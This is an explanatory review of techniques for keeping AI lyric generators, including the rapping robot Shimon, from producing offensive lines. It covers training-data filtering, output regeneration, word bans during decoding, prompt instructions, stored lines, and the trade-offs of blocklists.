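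Comparing the models at the same steering strength is therefore a little unfair, because the same steering damages one more than the other. It makes more sense to compare them at about the same loss, where the 4chan model is still much less toxic. Under medium steering, it had a loss of 2.85 and a toxicity of 8.2, while the clean model under strong steering had a loss of 2.88 and a toxicity of 19.8.

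Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has separate dimensions for, so the directions for different concepts overlap. The researchers measure the "entanglement" of a concept by its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Each v is a direction of length 1, so if the overlap between toxicity and slang is 0.8, pushing the activations ten units away from toxicity also pushes them eight units away from slang. With an overlap of 0.2, the unwanted push is only two units. In a tiny artificial model, a rare pattern became less entangled with others as the researchers added more examples of it. By analogy, a model trained on more abusive text should represent abuse more distinctly, so steering can remove it with less damage to everything else.

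That account is plausible, but the billion-parameter experiments support it only indirectly. The researchers showed that simple classifiers could detect toxicity from a model's activations more accurately when the model had been trained on 4chan. They didn't measure how much toxicity overlaps with every other concept, which would be very hard.

Beyond 10% 4chan text, toxicity under steering began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. The benefit also depended on the method of correction. With further training that teaches a model to prefer some answers over others, adding 10% 4chan text lowered toxicity from 38.9 to 27.5. With ordinary further training on good examples, the same addition lowered it only from 39.3 to 37.6. Without any correction, adding 4chan text makes a model more toxic.

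### The case for filtering

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) directly compared several ways of handling toxic training data. They trained one version of each model on unfiltered web text. For a second version, they removed texts that contained words on a banned list, and for a third, they removed texts that the Detoxify classifier scored above 0.25. They replaced the removed texts with clean text, so every version had the same amount of training data.

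Their own method keeps the toxic text but trains the model against it. It estimates how much more each word in the training data pushes the model towards toxic completions than towards harmless ones. The researchers select the words with the strongest toxic effect and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the collection, and reverse the sign of their loss terms. Training then penalises the model for assigning these words a high probability, whereas Wang and colleagues' method would have skipped them.

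To test a model, the team had it complete each prompt 25 times and recorded the highest toxicity score among the 25. These are the averages for a model with a billion parameters:

| Training method | Highest toxicity score | Prompts with at least one toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.585 | 59% | 18.7 |
| Word list | 0.458 | 45% | 18.5 |
| Classifier | 0.375 | 36% | 18.6 |
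| Penalty on selected words | 0.118 | 6.5% | 22.2 |

Filtering clearly helped, and the classifier helped more than the word list. Neither meaningfully worsened perplexity, though both slightly lowered accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage. But the best filtered model still produced at least one toxic completion for more than a third of the prompts. Half of the prompts were toxic themselves, which makes the test harsh. With harmless prompts, the share was 20% for the classifier and 26% for the word list, compared with 34% without a filter.

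The classifier's result is also a best case, because Detoxify both cleaned the training data and scored the output. When the researchers scored the output with a different classifier, designed to detect stereotypes and veiled insults, the score was 0.548 without a filter, 0.450 with the word list and 0.404 with Detoxify. The penalty method again did best, at 0.245.

In both this work and the 4chan experiments, less toxic training text gave less toxic output when developers made no later correction. The results differ when developers add one. In Coalson and colleagues' tests, training against toxic text also made the later correction work better. When they combined their method with a second program that lowers the chances of toxic words while the model writes, the highest toxicity score was 0.038, compared with 0.162 when they used that program on the unfiltered model.

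The penalised model had still read the toxic text, so this doesn't quite rebut Li and colleagues. A more direct test would have applied the same later correction to a model trained on word-filtered or classifier-filtered data, but Coalson and colleagues didn't report that result. Together, the experiments suggest that it may be better to keep offensive text and control what the model learns from it than to remove it.

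### Facts and habits

Filtering has worked much better when the aim was to keep knowledge of a subject out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models had far less knowledge of the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The effect lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, while other safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

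O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering has been less successful against toxicity because it removes precise knowledge better than it removes tendencies. A fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model that isn't trained on them can't easily work it out. But a model can learn contempt from novels, arguments and football reports, and express it in common words. The researchers present this explanation as speculation, but it fits the results so far.

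Offensive lyrics seem to involve both facts and habits. A rare slur is something like a fact, since a model is unlikely to write the word if it never appeared in the training data. An insult made of everyday words is closer to a habit. If filtering removes facts better than habits, cleaning the training songs should work fairly well against specific slurs and badly against cruelty. But specific words are also the easiest thing to catch with a list after the model has written them, so the training filter would help most with the words that least require it.

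The two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* could suit lyrics. A keyword list first picks out documents that contain at least two suspicious terms, and a slower classifier then checks only those. This saves a lot of computation because the list clears more than 90% of documents. It would save much less with hip-hop, since most of the songs in Shimon's collection contained a listed word, but the classifier could still keep harmless songs that the list flags, such as the one about a beaver dam.

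In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single words and parts of words to make models ignorant of medicine while preserving their knowledge of nearby subjects such as biology. In one version, they left medical words in the text but skipped them in the loss. In another, they also replaced the words with a placeholder so that the model couldn't use them as context.

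Both ways of filtering individual words damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. The effect grew with the size of the model. In the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, hiding the words set back the learning of medicine as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for removing whole documents.

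The filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the models with hidden words refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many others. This looks like the opposite of the 4chan result, and Rathi and Radford think the difference comes from the tasks. A model can recognise medical questions by their unfamiliar words, but it can't recognise toxic text that way because most of the words are familiar.

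### From web pages to songs

None of these general-text experiments tested lyrics, which differ in ways that could matter. Coalson and colleagues could replace every text they removed because the web has plenty of clean text. A team that cleans a hip-hop collection can't easily find thousands of replacement songs without swearing. Rap also differs from 4chan posts in that its swearing comes mixed with slang, jokes and dialect, and steering a model away from the swearing might weaken the rest. Researchers could check this by having listeners compare steered and unsteered verses.

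Many lyric generators start out as general-purpose language models. Bendali and colleagues trained GPT-2 on rap after it had already learned from other text, so cleaning the songs could affect only the last stage of its training. That stage can still make a large difference. When Coalson and colleagues applied their penalty to models that had already finished their main training, toxicity scores fell by a factor of three to five, with almost no loss of fluency. But they needed about 400 million words and word pieces to get a substantial reduction, while the cleaned rap collection had 4.5 million.

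Even perfectly clean training data wouldn't control what a model picks up during a show. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt. If a human rapper uses a slur that was absent from the training data, the slur enters the robot's prompt and the robot may repeat it.

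## Checking generated lines before they are sung

Output filtering can catch a slur whether it came from the training songs or from the rapper's last line. When the filter blocks a line, the usual response is to generate another. This is simple to program, but it takes time and makes offensive lines that the filter can't recognise slightly more common.

### Generate, test, discard, repeat

A program that writes a verse with regeneration follows these steps:

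1. Generate one line, using the lines accepted so far as context.
2. Run the filter on it.
3. If it passes, add it to the verse and go on to the next line.
4. If it fails, delete it and return to step 1.
5. If time runs out, use a safe line that somebody checked before the show.

The program should test each line before writing the next, since the next line may have to rhyme with it. If it blocks a line, it has to delete that line from the model's context as well as from the verse, or the model will continue from the swear word. It also has to sample randomly from the model's predictions on each new attempt, because always picking the most probable word would produce the same blocked line every time.

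The safe line is necessary because there is no guaranteed limit on how many samples a program must reject before one passes, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used a different fallback. Their program generated up to four continuations of a prompt and stopped at the first that a classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity. If all four failed, it returned the least toxic. With harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 fell from 44% to 5%, and with toxic prompts from 87% to 31%. A different classifier did the final scoring, so the filter was not evaluated by its own scores. Output filtering also reduced toxicity more than the team's strictest training-data filter, which discarded 78% of the documents and still left 17% and 41%. But the least toxic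 of four bad lines can still be bad, so a prepared line is the better fallback on stage.

### How long it takes

If the filter blocks a share p of lines, a clean line takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average. With p = 0.2, a line takes 1.25 tries and an eight-line verse takes 10.

Throwing away the whole verse whenever one line fails is much slower than replacing only that line. If each line has an 80% chance of passing, all eight pass with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the program needs about six verses on average, or 48 lines. Abandoning each verse at its first blocked line reduces this to about 25 lines.

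To turn this into seconds, suppose the program takes 0.3 seconds to write and check a line:

| Share of lines blocked | Redrawing single lines | Redrawing whole verses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.4 lines, 2.5 seconds | 12 lines, 3.6 seconds |
| 20% | 10 lines, 3 seconds | 48 lines, 14 seconds |
| 50% | 16 lines, 4.8 seconds | 2,048 lines, 10 minutes |

Savery and colleagues mostly ran Shimon at 80 to 160 beats per minute, where a four-beat bar lasts 1.5 to 3 seconds. Redrawing single lines at p = 0.2 takes one or two bars, which a drummer can easily fill. Redrawing the whole verse would take five to ten bars, which is longer than Shimon's 11.7-second delay.

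These are averages, so a live show needs extra time for unlucky runs. For a 99% chance of finishing the verse, the program needs time for 15 single lines (4.5 seconds) or 26 whole verses (about a minute).

Redrawing single lines also lets the performance start as soon as the first line passes. While the robot raps that line for a bar, the program has time for five to ten tries at the next one. Shimon couldn't work quite like this, because it picked all its lines together from one large batch. Savery and colleagues acknowledged that replacing discarded text adds processing time, but they considered it worthwhile.

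### What the filter does to the remaining lines

When a program discards some lines and draws again, the lines that pass have to make up 100% of the output. Each becomes more likely by the same factor:

P(line, given that it passes) = P(line) ÷ (1 − P(blocked))

Suppose the filter blocks 20% of lines, and another 5% are offensive in ways that it doesn't recognise. The factor is 1/0.8, or 1.25:

| | Written by the model | Sung after regeneration |
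|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 20% | 0% |
| Offensive but unrecognised | 5% | 6.25% |
| Harmless | 75% | 93.75% |

The filter is still worth having, because it reduces the offensive share from 25% to 6.25% if every blocked line was offensive. But an eight-line verse still has a 40% chance of containing at least one offensive line the filter didn't recognise. The factor also depends on how much the filter blocks. If it blocked one line in forty, the rough estimate for Shimon's training songs, the factor would be only 1.03.

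Generating more candidate lines helps only up to a limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studies AI systems that generate many answers and submit one that an imperfect checker accepts. If *a* is the share of answers that are both right and accepted, and *s* is the share accepted, the chance of submitting a right answer after *N* tries is (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*). With *a* = 0.75 and *s* = 0.80, that chance is 75% after one try, 90% after two and 93.6% after four. It never exceeds *a*/*s*, or 93.75%, because extra tries make it more likely that some answer is accepted, but not that an accepted answer is right.

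A second filter helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Iyengar found that for a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems, at least six of eight language models judged the answer correct. Lyrics classifiers trained on the same explicit labels might well make the same mistakes as each other. If a second filter caught half of the unrecognised lines in the example, their share of the output would fall from 6.25% to 3.2%.

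So far the example has used the same percentages for every prompt, but some prompts are more likely than others to produce toxic text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of 100,000 sentence openings, includes 327 that led every model tested to produce at least one highly toxic text. Many of these openings were toxic themselves, while others were harmless but stopped partway through a set phrase, for example after "full of".

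A line that passes the filter after several failed tries is more likely to be offensive than one that passes on the first, which matters for how many tries a program should allow. Suppose nine prompts in ten are ordinary, and for these the filter blocks 10% of lines and misses another 2% that are offensive. The tenth prompt is meant to provoke offensive lyrics, and for it the filter blocks 80% of lines and misses another 10% that are offensive. A line that passes on the first try is then offensive about 3% of the time. One that passes after four failures is offensive about half the time, because a prompt that fails four times in a row is almost always a provocation. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports the same pattern in computer code. The easy tasks were solved within a few attempts, and on the hard ones that remained, code that passed the tests was more likely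 to be wrong.

So the program should stop after a few tries, perhaps four, and use the safe line. In this example, it would use that line once in 10,000 lines for ordinary prompts and about 41% of the time for provocations.

### Banning words while the model writes

A program can avoid discarding finished lines by setting the probability of every banned word to zero before the model picks each word. The other words' probabilities then scale up so that they sum to one. This is a form of constrained decoding, which restricts a model's choices while it writes. The method has two problems.

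Models write in pieces that are often smaller than words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may write as "cat" followed by "atonic". A program that bans "cat" also bans every other word that starts with that piece. If it bans "atonic" instead, the model can get stuck in the middle of a word.

Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, measured how much worse it is to get stuck there. They repeatedly blocked a model's two favourite next pieces while it solved school maths problems. One model still got 81% right when they did this only at the start of words, but 1% when they did it in the middle. Even the mildest blocking at word starts made the answers about 1.4 times as long, which would be awkward in a line that has to fit a bar. (They interfered at nearly every word, so a short list of swear words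 would do far less damage.)

Banning phrases by removing their pieces from a model's vocabulary can also remove unrelated words, and these losses add up. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which players describe a word without using certain others. One card forbade the exclamation "per la miseria". Because the phrase contains the ordinary words "per" ("for") and "la" ("the"), the ban removed 2,171 pieces from the model's vocabulary, including many unrelated words. When Paech and colleagues banned 8,000 overused phrases this way, a rating of the model's writing fell from 68 out of 100 to 28, with bad spelling, repetition and incoherence.

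The second problem is that by the time the ban takes effect, the model may have written a line that only the banned word can finish. This would happen even if every word were a single piece. In the earlier couplet, the second line has to rhyme with "jam". Suppose that after "The driver shut the doors and", the model is equally likely to write "left me with the pram" or "didn't seem to give a". After "give a", it writes "damn" 98% of the time and "lamb" 2% of the time.

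| Ending | No filter | Discard the line and redraw | Ban "damn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| left me with the pram | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| didn't seem to give a damn | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| didn't seem to give a lamb | 1% | 2% | 50% |

Redrawing keeps the pram line 50 times as likely as the lamb line, as in the original model. The ban makes the two equally likely, even though the lamb line is nonsense. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general rule that, at each step, a ban divides a text's probability by the total probability of the options still allowed. Here those options had only 2% of the probability after "give a", so the ban made the lamb line 50 times as likely as it was before.

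Redrawing single lines has a milder form of the same fault, because it never reconsiders the first line. A first line that ends in "jam" stays just as common however often the next line rhymes it with "damn", whereas redrawing whole verses would make it rarer. This distortion seems acceptable given the time saved, since a redrawn line has many other possible wordings.

### Going back part of the way

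Some recent methods go back to an earlier point in a line instead of restarting it. Paech and colleagues' program checks for banned phrases after the model writes each token (a word or part of a word). When a banned phrase appears, the program returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. With "catatonic" banned, the model can still write other words that start with "cat". The program removed all banned phrases without reducing the quality rating, but it cut the model's writing speed by 69% with 1,000 phrases and by 96% with 8,000. A list as short as Shimon's would cause far fewer interruptions.

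This solves the problem with word pieces but not the one with the lamb. If the list contains only "damn", the program goes back one word and still has to finish "didn't seem to give a". Listing the whole phrase "give a damn" would send it back to "give", where it has more ways to continue the line, but somebody would have to think of every such phrase.

Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, solve this exactly by keeping a record of rejected lines. After the model writes "give a damn" once, their program records that 98% of what follows "give a" is forbidden. On the next try, it lowers the probability of "didn't seem to give a" from 50% to about 2%, which is its share of the permitted lines. The output has the same probabilities as with discarding and redrawing, but the program wastes fewer tries as it goes on. The method works best with many samples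 from one prompt, but in a rap battle the prompt keeps changing. It also saves little when four lines in five already pass.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) describes ordinary word-by-word constraints as "both slow and greedy." Its method generates several texts at once and gives each a weight that corrects for the distortion such constraints cause.

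Bans don't always make the writing worse. In the Taboo experiment, people guessed the target word from 38% of the descriptions written under bans and 23% of those written by models that were only told the rules. Candussio and colleagues think bans pushed the models towards more precise paraphrases, while instructions made them vague. But about 6% of the descriptions written under bans slipped into another language, and one described semolina as a salty drop of liquid, like a tear.

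*Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) had a less encouraging result when it added a word ban to a method that, much like steering, nudges a model away from toxic text. With the weakest nudge, the average maximum toxicity score fell from 0.83 to 0.52, but perplexity rose from 5.7 to 14.2. The increase is large, even though the prompts were chosen to be hard and perplexity rises with any unexpected word, including a good one. A rhyming line also leaves fewer ways to avoid a banned word than ordinary prose does.

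### Bleeping and substitution

A bleep or a moment of silence keeps the rhythm and avoids redrawing lines, so the unrecognised lines stay at 5% of the output instead of rising to 6.25%. Either would have been easy to add to Shimon, whose software already splits the synthesised speech into words to place them on the beat.

Listeners can often guess a bleeped word. If one line ends in "jam" and the next ends "didn't seem to give a" followed by a bleep, the rhyme makes the word obvious. The bleep also shows everyone that the robot was about to swear, which might be funny in a bar but unwelcome at a school. If the line insults someone, bleeping one word leaves the rest of the insult in place.

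Offensive words are hard to replace with milder ones because few substitutes fit the rhyme and rhythm, as Shimon's makers found with the training songs. A clumsy substitute does less harm in the output, where it spoils only one line and doesn't affect the model's training. A program could try a substitute first and generate a new line only if the substitute doesn't rhyme.

### Telling the model not to swear

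The easiest method is to put the rule in the prompt. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested how well this works on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer. Each time, the prompt told the model not to use that word. The model used it anyway in 5% of samples when it had been unlikely to choose the word in the first place, and in 44% when it had been very likely to. Rana fitted a curve to the results:

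P(using the forbidden word) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

P₀ is the word's probability without the instruction. For "damn" after "give a", P₀ is 0.98 and the curve gives 44%. A one-word answer differs from a song lyric because a model writing a whole line could avoid "give a" from the start. But the instruction seems weakest where the swear word is the obvious choice, as it often is at the end of a rhyming line.

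Naming a forbidden word in the instruction can make the word more likely to appear, which happened in 27% of the cases where the instruction failed. Rana suggests describing what to avoid without naming it, and filtering the output in the hard cases.

Better models follow such rules more reliably. In the Taboo experiment, a 20-billion-parameter model obeyed the rules 72% of the time when it answered directly and 97% when it reasoned first. Reasoning adds a delay, which matters less for a song service than for a rapping robot. Even 97% isn't enough for a show with hundreds of lines, but an instruction works well alongside a filter. If the instruction reduces blocked lines from 20% to 5%, the eight-line verse takes an average of 8.4 generated lines instead of 10, and filtering makes unrecognised lines 1.05 times as common instead of 1.25 times.

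### Training the habit out

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, can make banned phrases rarer without slowing the model down. Paech and colleagues collected training examples with their backtracking program. Each time it caught a banned phrase, they saved the text before it, the piece that started the phrase, and several sensible alternatives. They trained the model to score the alternatives higher than the rejected piece, stopping once the gap was wide enough and penalising changes to the scores of the rest of its vocabulary.

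This removed 83% to 92% of the banned phrases and left the quality rating about the same. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another, removed 80% to 82% and lowered the rating from 68 to between 55 and 63.

The phrases were clichés such as "voice barely above a whisper", and Paech and colleagues leave toxic text to future work. If the method did as well on swearing, a model with 20% of its lines blocked might drop to about 2%. The verse would still need a filter but would rarely have to be regenerated. However, every change to the list requires more training.

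### Writing the lines in advance

When nothing has to be improvised, the program can write all its lines in advance. Google did this for Verse by Verse, a website that suggests lines to people writing poems. *Augmenting Poetry Composition with Verse by Verse* (Uthus, Voitovich and Mical, 2021) describes how the website works.

Researchers trained a model on about 1.1 million lines of English poetry, made 22 copies, and trained each copy further on the work of one classic American poet. Each copy then wrote as many lines as it could. At every step, the program extended each unfinished line in several ways, using the most probable next piece of text and every alternative that was nearly as probable. It kept up to 100 million unfinished lines.

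Filters then removed lines with offensive words, unbalanced quotation marks, unsupported syllable counts, or a pattern of word types, such as nouns and verbs, that appeared in no line of the poetry collection. They also removed any line that the real poet had already written. This left 26.9 million lines, between 60,000 and 8.3 million per poet, each stored with its syllable count and rhyme. When a user writes a line, a second model searches these lines for ones that would follow it well. Because the lines are generated and filtered beforehand, blocking one doesn't make the user wait.

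The store also lets the developers test a filter before using it. Some words are offensive only in combination. Uthus and colleagues could search the store for such a combination and check whether banning it would also remove too many harmless lines. If it would, they could narrow the rule. A live generator doesn't allow this test because the lines a new rule would block don't exist yet. Uthus and colleagues don't report how many lines each filter removed, so the benefit is hard to measure.

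Evaluators judged 47% of the machine's four-line poems to be human work, compared with 83% of those by real poets. They also rated the machine's poems lower for readability, relevance, emotion and sound.

Even a store of finished lines can be too big for people to check. At three seconds a line, one person would need about 11 years of full-time work to read 26.9 million lines. But a stage show needs far fewer, and one person could read 5,000 in an afternoon. The robot would then sing only lines that a person had approved, though an approved line could still be an unfortunate reply to what the rapper had just said.

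Using only stored lines makes a performance less spontaneous. A store of 5,000 lines may have nothing about the rapper's shoes, and the audience of a rap battle has come to hear the robot answer the rapper. In such a show, the robot could improvise most of its lines and keep the store for step 5, when time runs out. If the store records rhymes, as Google's did, the program can pick a safe line that rhymes with the one before.

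## How word lists work and how well they detect explicit lyrics

Regeneration, backtracking and stored lines all depend on a test for which lines to reject. The simplest test is a blocklist. Shimon's makers used one with 28 words, and C4's developers used a public list of "dirty" words to filter web text. A programmer can write the matching program in a few minutes, but must first decide what counts as the same word.

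### Matching a line against a list

Suppose the list contains "damn" and the generator writes "DAMN, the d4mned car stalled". (People type such spellings on lyrics websites, so a model can learn them.) A typical matcher prepares the line in four steps and then makes the comparison:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Change capitals to lower case | damn, the d4mned car stalled |
| Split into words | damn / the / d4mned / car / stalled |
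| Normalise characters | damn / the / damned / car / stalled |
| Reduce inflected forms | damn / the / damn / car / stall |
| Compare with the list | two matches, so the line fails |

A word-list filter first converts all letters to the same case, because computers store "D" and "d" as different characters. It then splits each line at the spaces and trims punctuation from the ends of words. Next, it normalises the words by replacing characters that stand in for letters, such as "4" for "a", and may shorten stretched words like "daaaamn". A program called a stemmer then strips common endings such as "-ed" and "-ing". Finally, the filter looks up each word in the list, which takes about the same time whether the list has 28 words or 28,000.

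Most of these steps can also cause mistakes. Stemming catches "damned", but it also blocks a line about "damning evidence", and common stemmers don't reduce "damnation" to "damn". Deleting all punctuation lets the matcher recognise "d.a.m.n", but it also turns "he'll" into "hell", which would wrongly flag many love songs. Chen et al. (2023), in *A novel approach for explicit song lyrics detection*, removed both punctuation and numbers before giving lyrics to their classifiers. With a blocklist, removing numbers would change "d4mn" to "dmn", so the filter would miss it.

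To detect a three-word phrase on the list, the program has to compare it with every run of three consecutive words in the lyrics. A generator that checks one line at a time will miss a phrase that runs across two lines unless each check includes the last few words of the previous line.

### Words inside other words

The matcher above compares whole words, so it misses "goddamn" unless the list includes it separately. Substring matching looks for listed words even inside longer words. It catches "goddamn", but if the list contains "ass", it also blocks "bass", "brass" and "class".

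Language Log's *Taboo toponymy* calls substring matching the far more dangerous of the two methods and gives the best-known example. In 1996, the internet provider AOL refused to register people from the English town of Scunthorpe because the second to fifth letters of its name spell a strong obscenity. According to Vice, AOL learned of the fault when a resident, Doug Blackie, tried to sign up. Programmers now call this kind of false alarm the Scunthorpe problem. Built In's *Facebook FAIL* quotes an advertiser whom Facebook warned about inappropriate language in 2016 as soon as he typed the town's name.

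There are several ways to reduce false matches, each with a drawback. Whole-word matching no longer flags "Scunthorpe", but it misses "goddamn" if the list contains only "damn". Adding a list of exceptions to substring matching works for "bass", "brass" and "class", but somebody also has to think of "cassette", "embassy" and "molasses".

Removing a word from the list prevents the false alarms it causes, but the filter then misses the word itself. Twitter had both problems in May 2020. Its filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, an adviser to the British prime minister, out of the trending topics because his surname contains a sexual word. Misspellings of his name trended instead, according to a Guardian report quoted in Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*. A shorter form of the same word wasn't on the list, apparently because it would have blocked "scum" and "cumbersome",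 so a rude hashtag containing it also trended (Fudzilla, 2020).

A better fix is to choose the matching method for each word. CleanSpeak, a commercial filter described by Built In, has a setting for this. A long, distinctive swear word can safely match anywhere, even inside another word, but a short one like "ass" should match only as a whole word.

Whole-word matching still causes false alarms when a listed word also has a harmless meaning. At an online fossil conference in 2020, a dinosaur expert typed "Hell Creek Formation", the name of a famous group of rocks, and the chat displayed "\*\*\*\* Creek Formation", according to Smithsonian Magazine. The filter also blocked "bone". Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* points out that such words might be reasonable to block elsewhere. No matching method can fix this, because the list is wrong for that audience.

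Wrongly blocked words matter less on stage, because a robot that can't say "bass" can write another line, whereas Doug Blackie couldn't easily change where he lived. An operator could therefore use substring matching for more words than a website would. But if the list contains "ass" and the human rapper is called Cassie, the robot can't say her name.

### Learning a list from songs

Researchers can also calculate a list from songs that already carry explicit labels. Fell and colleagues, whose comparison of detection methods appeared earlier, gave each word a score:

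score of a word = its frequency in explicit songs ÷ its frequency in clean songs

Fell and colleagues scored each word by dividing its frequency in explicit songs by its frequency in clean ones. A swear word that appeared 300 times per million words in explicit songs and 6 times per million in clean ones would score 50. If "morning" appeared 200 times per million in explicit songs and 250 in clean ones, it would score 0.8. They left out very common words and words that appeared only once. A word whose single appearance was in an explicit song would have an infinite score. They then kept the *n* words with the highest scores and called a song explicit if it contained at least one of them.

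A longer word list catches more explicit songs but wrongly flags more clean ones. The team had 179,391 English songs, of which 17,808 (9.9%) carried an explicit label from Deezer. They used 60% of the songs for learning, 20% for choosing settings such as list length, and 20% for the final test. The best list had 32 words.

Researchers compared a simple word-list filter with four more elaborate methods. The first gave each of 128 listed words a weight and added up the weights of those in the lyrics, so that a weak sign of explicitness wasn't enough on its own. The second did the same with 929,000 words and word pairs. The third was BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model that Google developed in 2018. The fourth was a smaller neural network that examines short runs of neighbouring words.

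Fell and colleagues published precision and recall as averages over explicit and clean songs. The approximate figures for explicit songs alone, in the last two columns, follow from those averages:

| Method | Macro-averaged F1 | Recall, explicit songs | Precision, explicit songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "clean" | 47.4% | 0% | none flagged |
| List of 32 words | 77.3% | 57% | 61% |
| 128 weighted words | 78.5% | 69% | 56% |
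| 929,000 weighted words and pairs | 78.0% | 69% | 55% |
| BERT | 77.7% | 49% | 74% |
| Smaller neural network | 79.6% | 60% | 67% |

The list's macro-averaged score of 77.3% overstates how well it finds explicit songs, because it averages about 96% for clean songs with 58.9% for explicit ones. In 1,000 songs, about 99 would be explicit. The list would catch 56 of these, miss 43 and wrongly flag about 36 clean songs.

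Despite their similar averages, the methods also make very different errors. BERT and the 32-word list are less than half a point apart, but BERT missed half of the explicit songs and was right more often than the list when it flagged one. For a show, where missing an explicit song is worse than flagging a clean one, the 128 weighted words would be the best choice in the table, even though the smaller neural network has the highest F1.

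BERT may have been at an unfair disadvantage because it processed only the first 256 words or word pieces of each song, while the word list covered the full lyrics. BERT could not have detected a swear word in the last verse of a long rap. It is also much smaller than current language models, which are much better at interpreting the meaning of a line.

### The songs the list missed

Fell and colleagues read the lyrics of 13 explicit songs that the word list had classified as clean and the smaller network had classified as explicit with at least 80% confidence, to find out what the network had detected.

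Four of the songs contained swear words that weren't on the list. Some were masked or unusual spellings that appeared too rarely to be included. Others were ordinary swear words, such as "shit", that a person writing a list would put down first. They missed the top 32 because they also appeared in songs without an explicit label. If the swear word in the earlier example appeared 30 times per million words in clean songs instead of 6, its score would drop from 50 to 10.

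Five songs were explicit because of what their words meant together. One line, "bombin on mc's, crushin crews with ease", contains no swear words, and a rapping robot might well produce a similar boast.

The researchers found nothing explicit in the last four songs. Three came from albums labelled explicit as a whole and had apparently inherited the label. The network had still classified all four as explicit with high confidence, so it may have been responding to their style or genre.

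The 13 songs can't show how common each kind of miss is, because the researchers looked only at songs that the network had caught. Songs that both methods missed might be explicit in subtler ways.

Some songs labelled clean are doubtful cases too. Meredith Brooks's "Bitch" has no explicit label, although the word is in the title and the chorus. She applies it to herself, along with "lover", "child" and "mother", to describe the conflicting expectations she faces. Another unlabelled song uses the same word as a verb meaning "complain". Johnny Cash's "The Christmas Guest" uses "cock" to mean a rooster. If a word list flags any of these songs, a test based on labels counts that as an error. That seems right for Cash's song, but a primary school might well want to block "Bitch".

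Rospocher (2022), in *Detecting explicit lyrics*, found the same problem with Italian songs. Three trained classifiers and a word list all flagged 35 songs that Spotify had not marked explicit. Rospocher reviewed the songs and judged them unsuitable for children. Correcting those 35 labels in a test of 6,727 songs raised the best classifier's macro-averaged F1 from 81.9% to 85.0%.

### Detecting rap instead of swearing

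About half of the 32 words on the learned list are typical of rap, including "thug", "beef" and "blunt". Fell, Cabrio and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that three others, "holla", "homie" and "rapper", are obviously not swear words. Their paper, *Love Me, Love Me, Say (and Write!) that You Love Me*, describes WASABI, the collection of two million songs from which the test songs came.

The scoring formula almost inevitably gives high scores to words typical of hip-hop, whether or not they are explicit. About 5% of the songs were hip-hop, and a third of those were labelled explicit, compared with a tenth of the whole collection. Hip-hop therefore made up about 17% of the explicit songs but only 4% of the clean ones. A word that was equally common in explicit and clean hip-hop and never appeared in other genres would score about 4.5, even though it doesn't help distinguish explicit rap songs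 from clean ones.

Words such as "rapper" and "homie" improve the list's test score because they indicate that a song is rap, and guessing that a rap song is explicit is right more often than guessing at random. They would be useless for filtering the lyrics of Shimon, a robot whose every line is rap, and would block a friendly greeting to its opponent that used them.

The bias can also spread to new classifiers. The WASABI researchers trained a classifier on 438,000 labelled English songs and used it to label 455,000 others. If that classifier, like the word list, treated rap words as signs of explicitness, it would have mislabelled some clean rap songs as explicit, and anyone who trained a new classifier on those labels would pass on the error.

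One remedy is to use as many explicit songs as clean ones in each genre. Vaglio, Hennequin and colleagues (2020), in *Audio-based Detection of Explicit Content in Music*, did this for Deezer's audio detector. They learned their keywords from 24,250 explicit songs and 24,250 clean ones, and the detector again worked best with 32 keywords.

As a benchmark, they also searched the written lyrics for the learned keywords, which avoided errors in recognising the sung words. This reached an F1 of only 73% on explicit songs. Half of the test songs were explicit, so flagging every song would have scored 67%. The 73% also can't be compared directly with the 58.9% for Fell and colleagues' list, because precision rises with the share of explicit songs. At the same rates of misses and false alarms, Fell and colleagues' list would score about 71% on a collection that was half explicit. The higher figure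 therefore isn't evidence of a better list, though the balanced test is fairer.

### Lists made by hand

Hand-made lists have generally scored worse than learned ones. *A Hybrid Modeling Approach for an Automated Lyrics-Rating System for Adolescents* (Kim and Yi, 2019) used about 70,000 songs in South Korea, where the government has people rate lyrics on whether they are suitable for teenagers. Fell and colleagues report that a hand-made list scored 49% on these songs, while a learned list of 25 words scored 75.6%. Adding a neural network to check the context raised the learned list's score to 78.1%.

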